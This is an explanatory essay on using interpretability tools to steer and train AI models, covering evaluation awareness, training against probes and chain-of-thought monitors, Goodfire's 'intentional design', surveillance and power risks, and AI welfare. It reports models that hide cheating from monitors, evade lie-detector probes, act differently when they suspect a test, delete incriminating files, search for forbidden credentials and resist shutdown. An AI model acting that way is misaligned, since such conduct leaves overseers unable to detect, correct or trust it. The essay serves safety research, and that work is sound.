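The effect of the edits varied a good deal between situations. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always said it suspected a test, and the edits raised misbehaviour only to a few percent (one or a few cases). In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and no edit produced any misbehaviour. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly and sometimes misbehaved more than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained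 part, but not all, of the improvement during training.

Even the highest figure, eight cases of misbehaviour in 100 scenarios, is imprecise. If the scenarios were a random sample of such situations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. It's also unclear how the edits affected the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the edited model deleted incriminating files without any of the written deliberation that normally comes before such an act. Anthropic suggested that the edit might have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or might have impaired its reasoning.

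### A causal test and a dependable safeguard

The Sonnet experiment provides good evidence that something related to evaluation awareness affects behaviour. For that, researchers only needed to change behaviour in some scenarios and show that comparable random edits didn't change it. But a safeguard has to work in nearly all the situations a model will encounter, including ones designed to defeat it. The Sonnet edits couldn't serve as a safeguard anyway, because they made the model behave worse.

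A developer might try to edit a model so that it always believes it is being tested. In a small test reported in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards evaluation awareness lowered its measured rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Few people would accept a safeguard that left the rate at about 40%. The edit could also backfire, because a model that believes everything is a test may treat real harm as pretend.

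Suppressing test awareness increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, but it didn't increase self-preservation in either of the models reported in the same study. Nemotron had rarely mentioned tests, though, so there may have been little to suppress. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable from its activations. So far, Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects". The 2025 finding has therefore not been followed by evidence that newer models are hiding much worse behaviour.

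An edit can also have the expected effect for a different reason than researchers assume. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, with features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features for scheming. Someone who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming was responsible. Anthropic considered whether a direction in Sonnet 4.5 might similarly have combined evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It thought this unlikely, because the prompt pairs didn't mention good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out.

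The most relevant evidence for agents comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which earlier versions of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that point and let the model continue with different edits to its internals. Counterintuitively, steering towards calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model was less likely to stop and think. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, as did steering towards traits such as caution.

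In one session, the model had searched for credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Steering either against or towards a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour. When steered against the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means and the search never came up, whereas when steered towards it, the model identified the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature increased the bad behaviour, while stronger steering reduced it. An engineer who turned down every feature with an alarming name might therefore suppress one that had been restraining the model.

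Supporters of steering can fairly say that no behavioural test would have revealed all this. Anthropic recommends making white-box audits standard in pre-release safety testing. Ho's hope of "surgical edits" is more ambitious, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis do shift the behaviours they target, but Tang, Ong and Raj all found unwanted side effects.

Critics can also point out that a prompt can change behaviour far more than steering does. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test. On a set of harmful requests, it did so 5% of the time. Steering raised this to 40.8%, and a sentence in the prompt saying that this was an evaluation raised it to 94.3%. A sentence saying that it was not an evaluation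 cut the rate below 1% on every dataset where the researchers compared the two methods, while steering away from evaluation left it at 90.6% on MMLU questions. However, a model that distrusted its developers might not believe the prompt.

For now, the critics have the better case on everyday control and the supporters on experiments. Steering might still be useful as a safeguard against models that ignore instructions, but researchers would first have to show that it works on such a model.

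### What a convincing demonstration would measure

Such a demonstration would need an agent that carries out long tasks with real tools and sometimes misbehaves despite clear instructions not to. The researchers would choose the edit and its strength in advance, as Raj did, and not change either afterwards. They would compare the edited agent with the same agent under a better prompt, after fine-tuning, and with a classifier that blocks forbidden actions. They would also need random edits that disrupt unrelated answers as much as the chosen edit does, which is a fairer comparison than random edits of the same size.

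Measuring how an edit affects the worst behaviour takes many runs because that behaviour is rare. If an agent did something destructive in 1% of runs and the edit reduced this to 0.1%, 100 runs of each version would typically produce one incident without the edit and none with it, a difference that could easily be luck. With 10,000 runs of each, there would be about 100 incidents without the edit and 10 with it. Restarting real sessions just before the harmful act, as Anthropic did, requires far fewer runs, but it only tests situations in which the agent has already gone wrong.

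Small side effects also add up over a long task. An edit that caused one extra mistake in every 1,000 steps would rarely show up in a short conversation, but an agent working for 1,000 steps would have about a 63% chance of making at least one. Researchers would therefore have to measure whole-task success, refusals and other misbehaviour, as well as scores on short questions.

The researchers would also have to check that the edit had removed the problem and not just the model's mention of it. This is difficult for evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of interpretability tool on their model, and none reliably predicted when it would produce the symbol. The model might also notice the edit. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to recognise steering, and the best detected it 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. The training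 also made the models easier to steer. But a model that detects an edit may also work out that it is in an experiment, so the researchers would need to test whether it behaves the same way when it notices the edit as when it doesn't.

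## Whether to train models on what the tools detect

Unlike steering, training changes a model's weights, so it could remove a fault for good. A developer could lower the model's reward whenever a detector finds something wrong in the model's activations. This might teach the model things that nobody can judge from its answers, but it might also teach the model to evade the detector.

### Two ways to earn the same reward

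The simplest method subtracts the detector's score from the usual reward:

reward = r − λs

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the detector's score, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) sets how heavily the detector counts. Suppose a coding model earns 1 for passing every test. On a hard task, honest code earns 0.6 on average and cheating earns 1. With λ = 1, the totals might be:

| Behaviour | Task reward | Detector's score | Total |
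|---|---|---|---|
| Honest code | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cheating the detector catches | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheating the detector misses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Cheating openly is now the worst choice, but cheating in a way the detector misses is the best. A larger λ wouldn't help, because honest code and hidden cheating get the same score from the detector. If the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the developer can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped getting caught.

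Training reinforces things the model already does, so hidden cheating has to turn up before training can make it more common, even if it would earn the highest total. On an easier task, where honest code also earned 1, honesty and hidden cheating would tie at 0.9, and the model would probably settle on whichever it found first. Much of the dispute is about how often honesty earns as much as hidden cheating.

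### The "most forbidden technique"

Yudkowsky included the problem in his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned this warning into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools for examining that process. His reason was that people need those tools to find out when the model is misbehaving.

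Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, was responding to an experiment OpenAI had just published. The researchers had a monitor read a model's chain of thought and penalised the model for reasoning that showed an intention to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that looked harmless, so the monitor no longer caught it. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

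The experiment produced both effects described in Yudkowsky's warning, first the improvement and later the concealment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) accepts the same trade-off but tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training against monitors.

Keeping a detector from influencing training at all is hard. OpenAI pointed out that if developers fix only the loopholes their monitor finds, they may slightly favour the kinds of cheating it misses, although OpenAI had seen no evidence of this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning misleading even when the monitor sees only final answers. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Such reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

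Developers can also train on chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the chains of thought of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to training signals. OpenAI had a similar accident with a grader that it used in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI checked for damage afterwards, but Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how the check could miss a model that had learned to leave only its misaligned aims out of its reasoning. A general score for how easy the reasoning is to monitor wouldn't change in that case.

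### How much carries over from text to activations

OpenAI penalised text, and a penalty on activations could work out better or worse depending on how the detector's score enters the training.

The riskiest option is to add the probe's score to the error that training reduces, and calculate how each of the model's weights should change to lower it. If a probe has the weights (0.5, 0, 1), the calculation will push the third activation down, push the first down half as hard and leave the second alone. These are exactly the changes needed to fool the probe. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) explains that a behaviour like reward hacking may depend on large circuits spread across the model, while the probe reads a single direction. Training can rotate the activations slightly much more easily than it can rebuild the circuits.

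Reinforcement learning is less direct. The model writes an answer, y, and the training program changes the weights roughly in proportion to

(r − λs) × ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability the model gave to that answer, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. The detector's score is only a number in this formula. It makes the whole answer more or less likely in future, without indicating which activations to alter.

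But the same was true of OpenAI's monitor, and the model still learned to fool it. The written reasoning was part of y, so training could directly reinforce a harmless-looking sentence. Training can reinforce a harmless-looking activation only indirectly, by reinforcing the answers that accompany it. This gives a reason to expect activations to remain more reliable than text, but a model could still learn to write answers that produce a low reading.

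Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a probe for lies. They built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained the probe on 5% of them. They labelled the rest as though human judges preferred lies they didn't notice to the truth, giving 2 points to a lie the probe missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie the probe caught.

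If the probe catches a share p of lies, a randomly chosen lie earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

which is less than the truth earns once p is above one-third. With p = 0.8, the average lie earns −0.4. But a model that discovers which lies the probe misses can earn 2 every time.

Whether the models learned to evade the probe depended partly on how much they explored. One training method, which had the model generate its own answers and reinforced the better ones, sometimes produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers and evaded the probe. Another method trained the model on a fixed set of answers, which gave it little chance to find new kinds of lie and kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of probe accuracy. The first method also produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies or the researchers penalised the model heavily enough for drifting from an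 honest starting point.

So the danger is real, but the predicted outcome doesn't always occur. Cundy and Gleave's setup was also an unusually hard test, because it rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. The test was easier in one way, because the models' developers had already trained them to be fairly honest.

### Goodfire's "intentional design"

Goodfire wants to avoid this contest between model and detector by controlling what a model learns. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes ordinary training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, hoping their tests catch everything important. McGrath wants them to see what each example is about to teach the model and choose which lessons it keeps.

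In his example, the training text solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model that learns from it gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to split the planned change to the weights into labelled parts, some about arithmetic and some about pirates. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. McGrath imagines an AI model doing this for every example, guided by a written constitution, and calls it "giving gradient descent a choice". (Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the weights.)

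McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate part of each weight change, fails because training finds another way to represent pirate talk as long as the data rewards it. His rule is to avoid fighting backprop, the calculation that works out how each weight should change. A method has to remove the reason to learn the unwanted behavior instead of blocking one way of learning it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a later Goodfire paper, explain how this could work. If training keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the best possible result gives each answer the probability

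new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets how strongly training resists change. Suppose β is 1 and the graders accidentally give flattery one extra point of reward. A flattering answer then becomes about 2.7 times as likely as it was, relative to an equally good plain one. Take the point away and the advantage disappears.

Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to remove flattery. Developers can filter the training data or subtract a flattery score from the reward. They can also prompt the model to flatter during training, or steer it towards flattery, and stop when training ends. The last two methods use the same principle as the preventative steering used with persona vectors.

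In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training data to teach the model traits such as overconfidence. All four approaches could reduce the traits substantially, though filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer.

The second method uses r − λs again and has the same weakness. If graders like all flattery but the detector picks up only the obvious kind, subtle flattery still earns the full point after obvious flattery stops earning anything extra. Prompting and steering seem safer because they give the model the reward for flattery without requiring it to learn anything, but they could still fail if some other kind of flattery earned even more.

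### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's main demonstration concerns hallucinations, the false claims that models make up. Checking facts with web searches is too slow and expensive to do throughout training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on an open model, Gemma 3 12B:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
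2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores become part of the reward. An AI judge also checks that the text is readable and on topic.

During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text, so changes to the new model's activations alone cannot change its reward.

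The complete system cut hallucinations by 58%. About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest more accurate, and 13 came from fixing individual claims. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't simply become evasive.

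Most of the 58% reduction therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use. The original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no extra training, achieved a reduction of roughly 30%. The clearest benefit of using probes as rewards was the lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000.

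The grading probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so this amount of training didn't ruin them by accident. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary for general readers, concludes that changing behaviour turned out to be "far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't really show this, because the probes read a frozen copy and the model would have gained nothing by changing its representations.

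Using a frozen copy also makes the probe more like a black-box monitor, such as the one OpenAI's model fooled by writing differently, because the score depends only on the text. Cundy and Gleave also measured evasion on the original model's activations, so their dishonest models must have evaded the probe through what they wrote. Prasad and colleagues accept that their model might learn to evade the probe this way with more training.

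Hallucination is also a fairly easy case. A model that doesn't know a date can say so and earn a good reward, whereas a model that pursues a hidden aim may have to give something up to become honest. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the data used to train the probes and did most of the evaluation, so a correction that fooled Gemini could have counted as a success. The researchers also checked many results by hand, however.

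### Where the pressure goes

Critics of intentional design reply that it works only if developers can correctly interpret everything a model might learn. If they can't, training pressure shifts to whatever their tools don't capture. This is a serious objection because sparse autoencoders leave out part of what a model represents. If a developer discards every part labelled "flattery", flattery through the unlabelled part may still be the model's best option.

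McGrath's pirate example supports the critics, since he admits that deleting the labelled part fails. He answers that better methods don't pressure the model to move the behaviour elsewhere. That may be true for a pirate accent, because a model can do maths without one, but it's much less likely when the misbehaviour earns the reward. If a test can only be passed by cheating, choosing which lessons the model learns from the data won't make honest code pass, so the developer has to fix the test.

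According to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 podcast *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire co-founders McGrath and Dan Balsam acknowledged that these techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most powerful systems yet. But the company has a strong incentive to change its position, since investors valued it at $1.25 billion in early 2026 and it sells a platform for "intentional model design".

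### Nanda's case for doing the research

Nanda doesn't know whether developers should ever train their most advanced models on what interpretability tools detect, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's answers, and he sees no reason in principle to forbid it for activations. Activations might reveal what answers can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching.

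He expects the best results where a good alternative is easy to learn. Training usually finds the easiest solution, so a safeguard only has to be harder to get around than the good behaviour is to learn.

He worries more about regularly retraining the probe, which may make the method more effective in the short run but more destructive later. Suppose a model learns to hide from a probe, and the developer trains a new one that finds the same deception in a different direction. Training then pushes the model to hide from the new probe too, and after enough rounds the model may no longer represent the deception in a way that any probe can read. If the developer uses a single frozen probe, researchers can probably still train a new one afterwards.

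A critic in the comments replied that Nanda had missed the main point, which is to keep some reliable detector out of training. Developers can train on a model's answers because they can still check its reasoning and its internals. If they also train on the internals and the misbehaviour seems to vanish, they may have nothing left to check. The critic also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had proved it caused concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

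Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, so more complex probes might still work if simple ones fail. He also thought early adoption was unlikely because of the work needed to change a company's training systems, but another commenter estimated that the engineering would take a few days. That estimate makes his reassurance about timing rather weak. His argument for research is stronger, since a company tempted to try the method will do less damage if outsiders already know how it fails.

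### Separating beliefs from desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are completely right about straightforward training of language models. But his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that the danger comes from a particular kind of feedback loop. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they can't see it. He concludes that the brain's reward system must read something from a person's beliefs, much as a probe reads activations.

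Feeling bad when a friend is suffering doesn't simply train people to stop knowing about it, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs improve by predicting what will happen, while rewards change what a person wants and don't directly rewrite the beliefs that triggered them. If an AI had the same separation, rewards based on a detector's output wouldn't directly push it to corrupt what the detector reads.

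Byrnes corrected himself within days. Suppose such a system already has two plans for deceiving people, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the second plan, but it would make that plan more common if the system ever tried it. The system might also arrive at undetected deception gradually, through plans that set off the detector slightly less each time.

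He still considers this design less obviously doomed than the usual one. It offers little help with today's language models, which have no known boundary between beliefs and desires. A commenter suggested applying the detector's feedback only to the weights responsible for desires, but admitted that such weights might not exist. Another commenter described a training loop that improves a model's written instructions instead of its weights. At the end of training, developers can read the instructions and remove anything they don't like. This avoids hidden changes to the weights, as long as the instructions remain in language that people can understand.

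### Keeping some detectors out of training

McGrath himself proposes preserving an independent check by using some interpretability tools in training and others in testing. Training tools have to run constantly, so they must use little compute. A final test happens only once, so it can use slower tools that need more compute, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

A held-out detector, which never influences training, is probably the most useful safeguard, because the others can fail without anyone noticing and it gives developers a chance to find out. Running the training detector on a frozen copy of the model removes the reward for disguising activations but not for writing deceptive text. Keeping the model close to its starting point helps only if it started out honest. A more accurate detector leaves fewer ways to evade it, but a model that explores enough may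 still find one.

A detector kept out of training to check the model has to be different enough from the one used in training. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably miss the same lies. McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that violated it might go undetected by all of them. He has more hope for flexible tools, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would damage those too.

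Developers also have to keep the detector held out in practice. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one that the detector scores lowest, they have selected for models that evade it. The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that companies would need technical barriers and outside checks, not just a policy.

An experiment could settle much of this if researchers could recognise misbehaviour without a detector. They could give a model coding tasks in which cheating scores higher than honest work, then check the finished programs for cheating. One copy of the model would train without a detector, and a second would train against a frozen one. A third would train against a detector that reads that copy's own activations as they change, and a fourth against a detector that the researchers keep retraining. They would continue training well after the results first look good,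 because OpenAI's model improved at first and only later learned to hide its cheating.

Suppose the true rate of cheating fell from 40% to 5% after training against a detector. If that detector measured 1% and a held-out detector measured 5%, the training would have worked fairly well and the held-out detector would still be accurate. This result, repeated with several kinds of detector and increasingly capable models, would be a good argument for Goodfire's approach. If both detectors measured 1%, the model would have learned to evade a detector it had never trained against. That would support banning the approach in the training of advanced models, even though cheating had fallen, because developers of a real system wouldn't know about the other 4%.

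The models in Goodfire's and Cundy and Gleave's experiments had at most 12 billion weights, and none was known to have a hidden aim. A more capable model might recognise the detector and work out how to evade it, rather than finding a method by chance. Researchers would therefore also need to test models that know they are training against a detector and have some reason to keep their aims.

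## Harm that tools for reading and steering AI could do

Most of the objections so far have been that the tools don't work well enough. The objections in this section get stronger as the tools improve. Interpretability is dual use, meaning the same tool or finding can be used to protect or to harm. Critics worry that it will help companies build more capable AI, help people misuse models or spy on their users, and strengthen whoever controls a model. It might also wrong the models, if they have interests that matter morally.

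### Speeding up the development of more capable AI

People find it hard to improve a machine they don't understand. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a July 2023 post, lists this among the problems interpretability is meant to solve, but a company could use the solution to make its models more powerful as well as safer. Segerie thought capabilities would benefit more than safety. Developers can easily measure whether a change makes a model cheaper or smarter, but nobody has a clear measure of safety.

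He gave the example of the logit lens, a technique that shows which token a model would predict at each of its middle layers. It hadn't produced a way to catch deception, but other researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster, by skipping the remaining layers once the prediction had settled. Those researchers didn't cite the logit lens, though, so they may not have needed it.

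The most concrete worry in 2023 was about H3, a language model design published in December 2022. Its designers said that Anthropic's work on induction heads had inspired them, and the designers of Hyena, a successor, said the same. In an ordinary transformer, each token draws on earlier ones through attention, which takes computation that grows with the square of the text's length, n. *Interpretability externalities case study* explains that H3's computation grows only with n log n. Ignoring constant factors, H3 takes about 100 times fewer steps than attention on a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 6,000 times fewer on a text of 100,000.

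Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that, as far as he knew, none of the advances credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He said that scaling up simple designs had beaten almost every attempt to build more structure into a network. He admitted that this was weak reassurance, because so few advances of any kind last that finding none from interpretability so far is little evidence that it won't produce one, and a single lasting advance could matter a great deal.

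His reply looks a little weaker today. Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in late 2023, builds partly on H3, and Nvidia has combined Mamba layers with attention in its Nemotron models. But researchers already had good reasons to look for a design that needs less computation than attention, and nobody can say how much later they would have found one without Anthropic's work.

The recent examples are mostly about training rather than architecture, except for Potts's, in which studying how transformers track word order led to models that accept much longer inputs. Prasad and colleagues' probes provided a cheap way to train a model to correct its false claims, and natural language autoencoders helped researchers find the badly translated examples that had made Claude answer in Russian. A model that makes up fewer facts and answers in the right language is safer, but it's also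 a better product. A commenter on one of the 2023 posts had predicted this, noting that a tool for debugging models is useful for nearly anything a developer wants to do with them. Goodfire sells tools for this purpose and describes its aim as moving to "intentionally designed systems".

None of these gains is dramatic, but that may be only because researchers still understand so little. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) collected several researchers' opinions. Bushnaq thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, an early model from 2019. He expected that insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. A commenter argued that it was "all one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Soares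 (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, similarly guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but that it would find some before it learned enough to make AI safe.

One reply is that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. If there are already many ways to make a model more capable, another may add little compared with the first workable way to align a powerful model. This is plausible, but it depends on how much the new method improves capabilities. An insight that cut the cost of training by 90% would matter even if many smaller improvements already existed.

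The objection applies much more to complete reverse-engineering than to monitoring. Researchers can learn almost nothing about how to design a better network from a probe for deception, but they might learn a lot from an account of how a model reasons. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both moved away from complete reverse-engineering, which probably reduces the risk that their work will advance capabilities. It also makes them less likely to reach the deep understanding that Bushnaq thought safety required.

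### Misuse and surveillance

Knowledge of a model's internals can help someone weaken its safeguards. This matters less for models that companies release openly, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards anyway. For other models, securing the weights is probably more important than keeping the research secret.

Tools that read a model could also be used for surveillance of its users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. When Claude answered in Russian, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. A company could use such descriptions to sort its customers, and a government could demand them to find people of a particular nationality or religion.

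The tool can reveal things that a model can't report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers gave the model blog posts by people in three age groups and English essays by people with nine different native languages, then asked about the writers using 32 wordings. With almost every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. It apparently had information about the writers that it couldn't use in its answers.

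But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so someone who wants to profile writers can give their text to a stronger model and ask it about them, without using interpretability tools.

Someone who can read a model's activations can infer personal information that the model refuses to state. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found that models refused over 98% of direct questions about people's demographics. Probes on the models' activations could still detect gender, race and social class from indirect clues, with scores of up to 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Running a probe takes so little computing power that a company could apply one to every message.

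Natural language autoencoders are less accurate. Potes Velasco and colleagues wrote 30 short prompts in Spanish and English. Ten contained one subtle clue that the user was Colombian, and ten contained no clue. At the end of the prompts, seven of the nine usable descriptions for those with a clue mentioned a nationality, compared with two of ten for those without a clue, which was the study's only statistically significant difference. Only one of the nine descriptions named Colombia. The tool often named another country instead, such as Spain, Turkey or Canada.

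A tool's errors wouldn't necessarily protect anyone from its misuse. Suppose a government wanted to find the 1% of a service's million users who belonged to a minority, and its tool detected 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. The tool would flag 9,000 members of the minority and 49,500 other people. A government that didn't mind harassing the wrong people might consider this good enough.

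Users could also benefit from seeing what a model has concluded about them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a model infers a user's gender from a message about going to the gym and lifting heavy weights. It cites earlier researchers who argued that developers have an ethical duty to show people such inferences, which users may want to correct. The experiment was rather artificial because the researchers made the model fill in a form asking for the user's gender. But people might well want to know if a chatbot had wrongly assumed they were a beginner or a man.

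A developer can limit surveillance by choosing a narrow tool. A probe for deception measures only deception, so it doesn't produce a record of anyone's nationality. A natural language autoencoder describes whatever it finds, so its descriptions may include personal details even when the developer is only looking for misbehaviour. This breadth helps developers find unexpected faults, but it also means they need rules about who may read the descriptions and how long to keep them.

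### Power for whoever controls a model

A model that reliably does what its controller wants is dangerous if the controller has bad intentions. A developer, or a few of its employees, might give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone but favoured a particular person or group in important decisions. Such a model could help someone seize power if governments and companies relied on millions of copies of it. Political censorship is a milder and more familiar case. Chinese developers already train chatbots to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

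Steering could make this kind of control harder to notice. A user may be able to extract a censor's instruction from a model's prompt, but a change to the activations leaves no text to extract. However, a censor would want to affect only certain subjects, and steering tends to disturb other behaviour too. For example, Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge so often that the change was obvious to everyone.

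For now, interpretability adds little to what a censor can do. Ordinary training can make a model avoid a subject or favour a person, usually with fewer side effects than steering. This would change if researchers learned to make the "surgical edits" that Goodfire hopes for, because people with bad intentions could make them too.

Supporters reply that the same tools could expose hidden control. There is some evidence for this with censorship, where a model may contain information that it doesn't reveal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes tests on models that researchers had trained not to reveal a particular word. An AI judge that read only descriptions of a model's activations could sometimes guess the word. For several of the words, it did better with descriptions of an early layer than with descriptions of the layer the tool had been trained on. An inspector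 could use a similar method to look for facts that a censored model still represents. People can also find a good deal of censorship just by asking about forbidden subjects and comparing the answers with those of other models.

A secret loyalty would be harder to find, because inspectors might not know whom the model favoured or when it would act. In what is probably the closest test so far, attempts to find the motive that researchers had planted in Claude usually failed, even with a natural language autoencoder. That model acted on its motive in ordinary conversations, whereas a model that acted on loyalty to its owner only during a coup might show no sign of it beforehand.

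Only people with a model's weights can read its activations, and they work for the company that might have planted a hidden loyalty in it. They might also test the model against the company's own detectors and adjust it until it passed. Exposing hidden control therefore requires inspectors who are independent of the developer and have access to the weights and to some detectors the developer hasn't seen.

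A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that governments already worry about a developer's influence over its models. The dispute began with a disagreement over what the military could do with Claude. It was not about interpretability, and no one needed to read or steer a model's activations to decide it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused. In early March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

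Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. It won in California in August, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported, but lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on 25 September. Two of the three judges held that the department had "ample support" to conclude that Claude posed a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

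The same two judges had raised the model's opacity when they heard the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticized Hegseth's decision and later dissented. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

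Each side had some reason to fear the other's control. The government didn't want to depend on a supplier that could change how its systems behaved, while Anthropic didn't want the government to use Claude for mass surveillance. Better interpretability could have helped the government check what Anthropic had put into the model, but it could also have helped a government remove the model's own reluctance to take part in surveillance. Whether removing that reluctance would be an improvement depends on how much one trusts the government.

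### Whether reading or altering an AI could wrong it

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that common safety measures, which include constraining, deceiving, watching and altering AI systems, would raise serious ethical questions if people applied them to humans or other animals without their consent. They find a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and avoiding harm to AI systems, and they want researchers to look for measures that do both.

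Reading a model's activations is a form of surveillance that extends to thoughts it hasn't expressed. Steering alters the model, and steering it to believe that a staged test is real also deceives it. Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview towards frustration and paranoia to see how they changed its behaviour. This was a harmless way to learn something useful if the model felt nothing, but it may have made the model suffer if it felt something.

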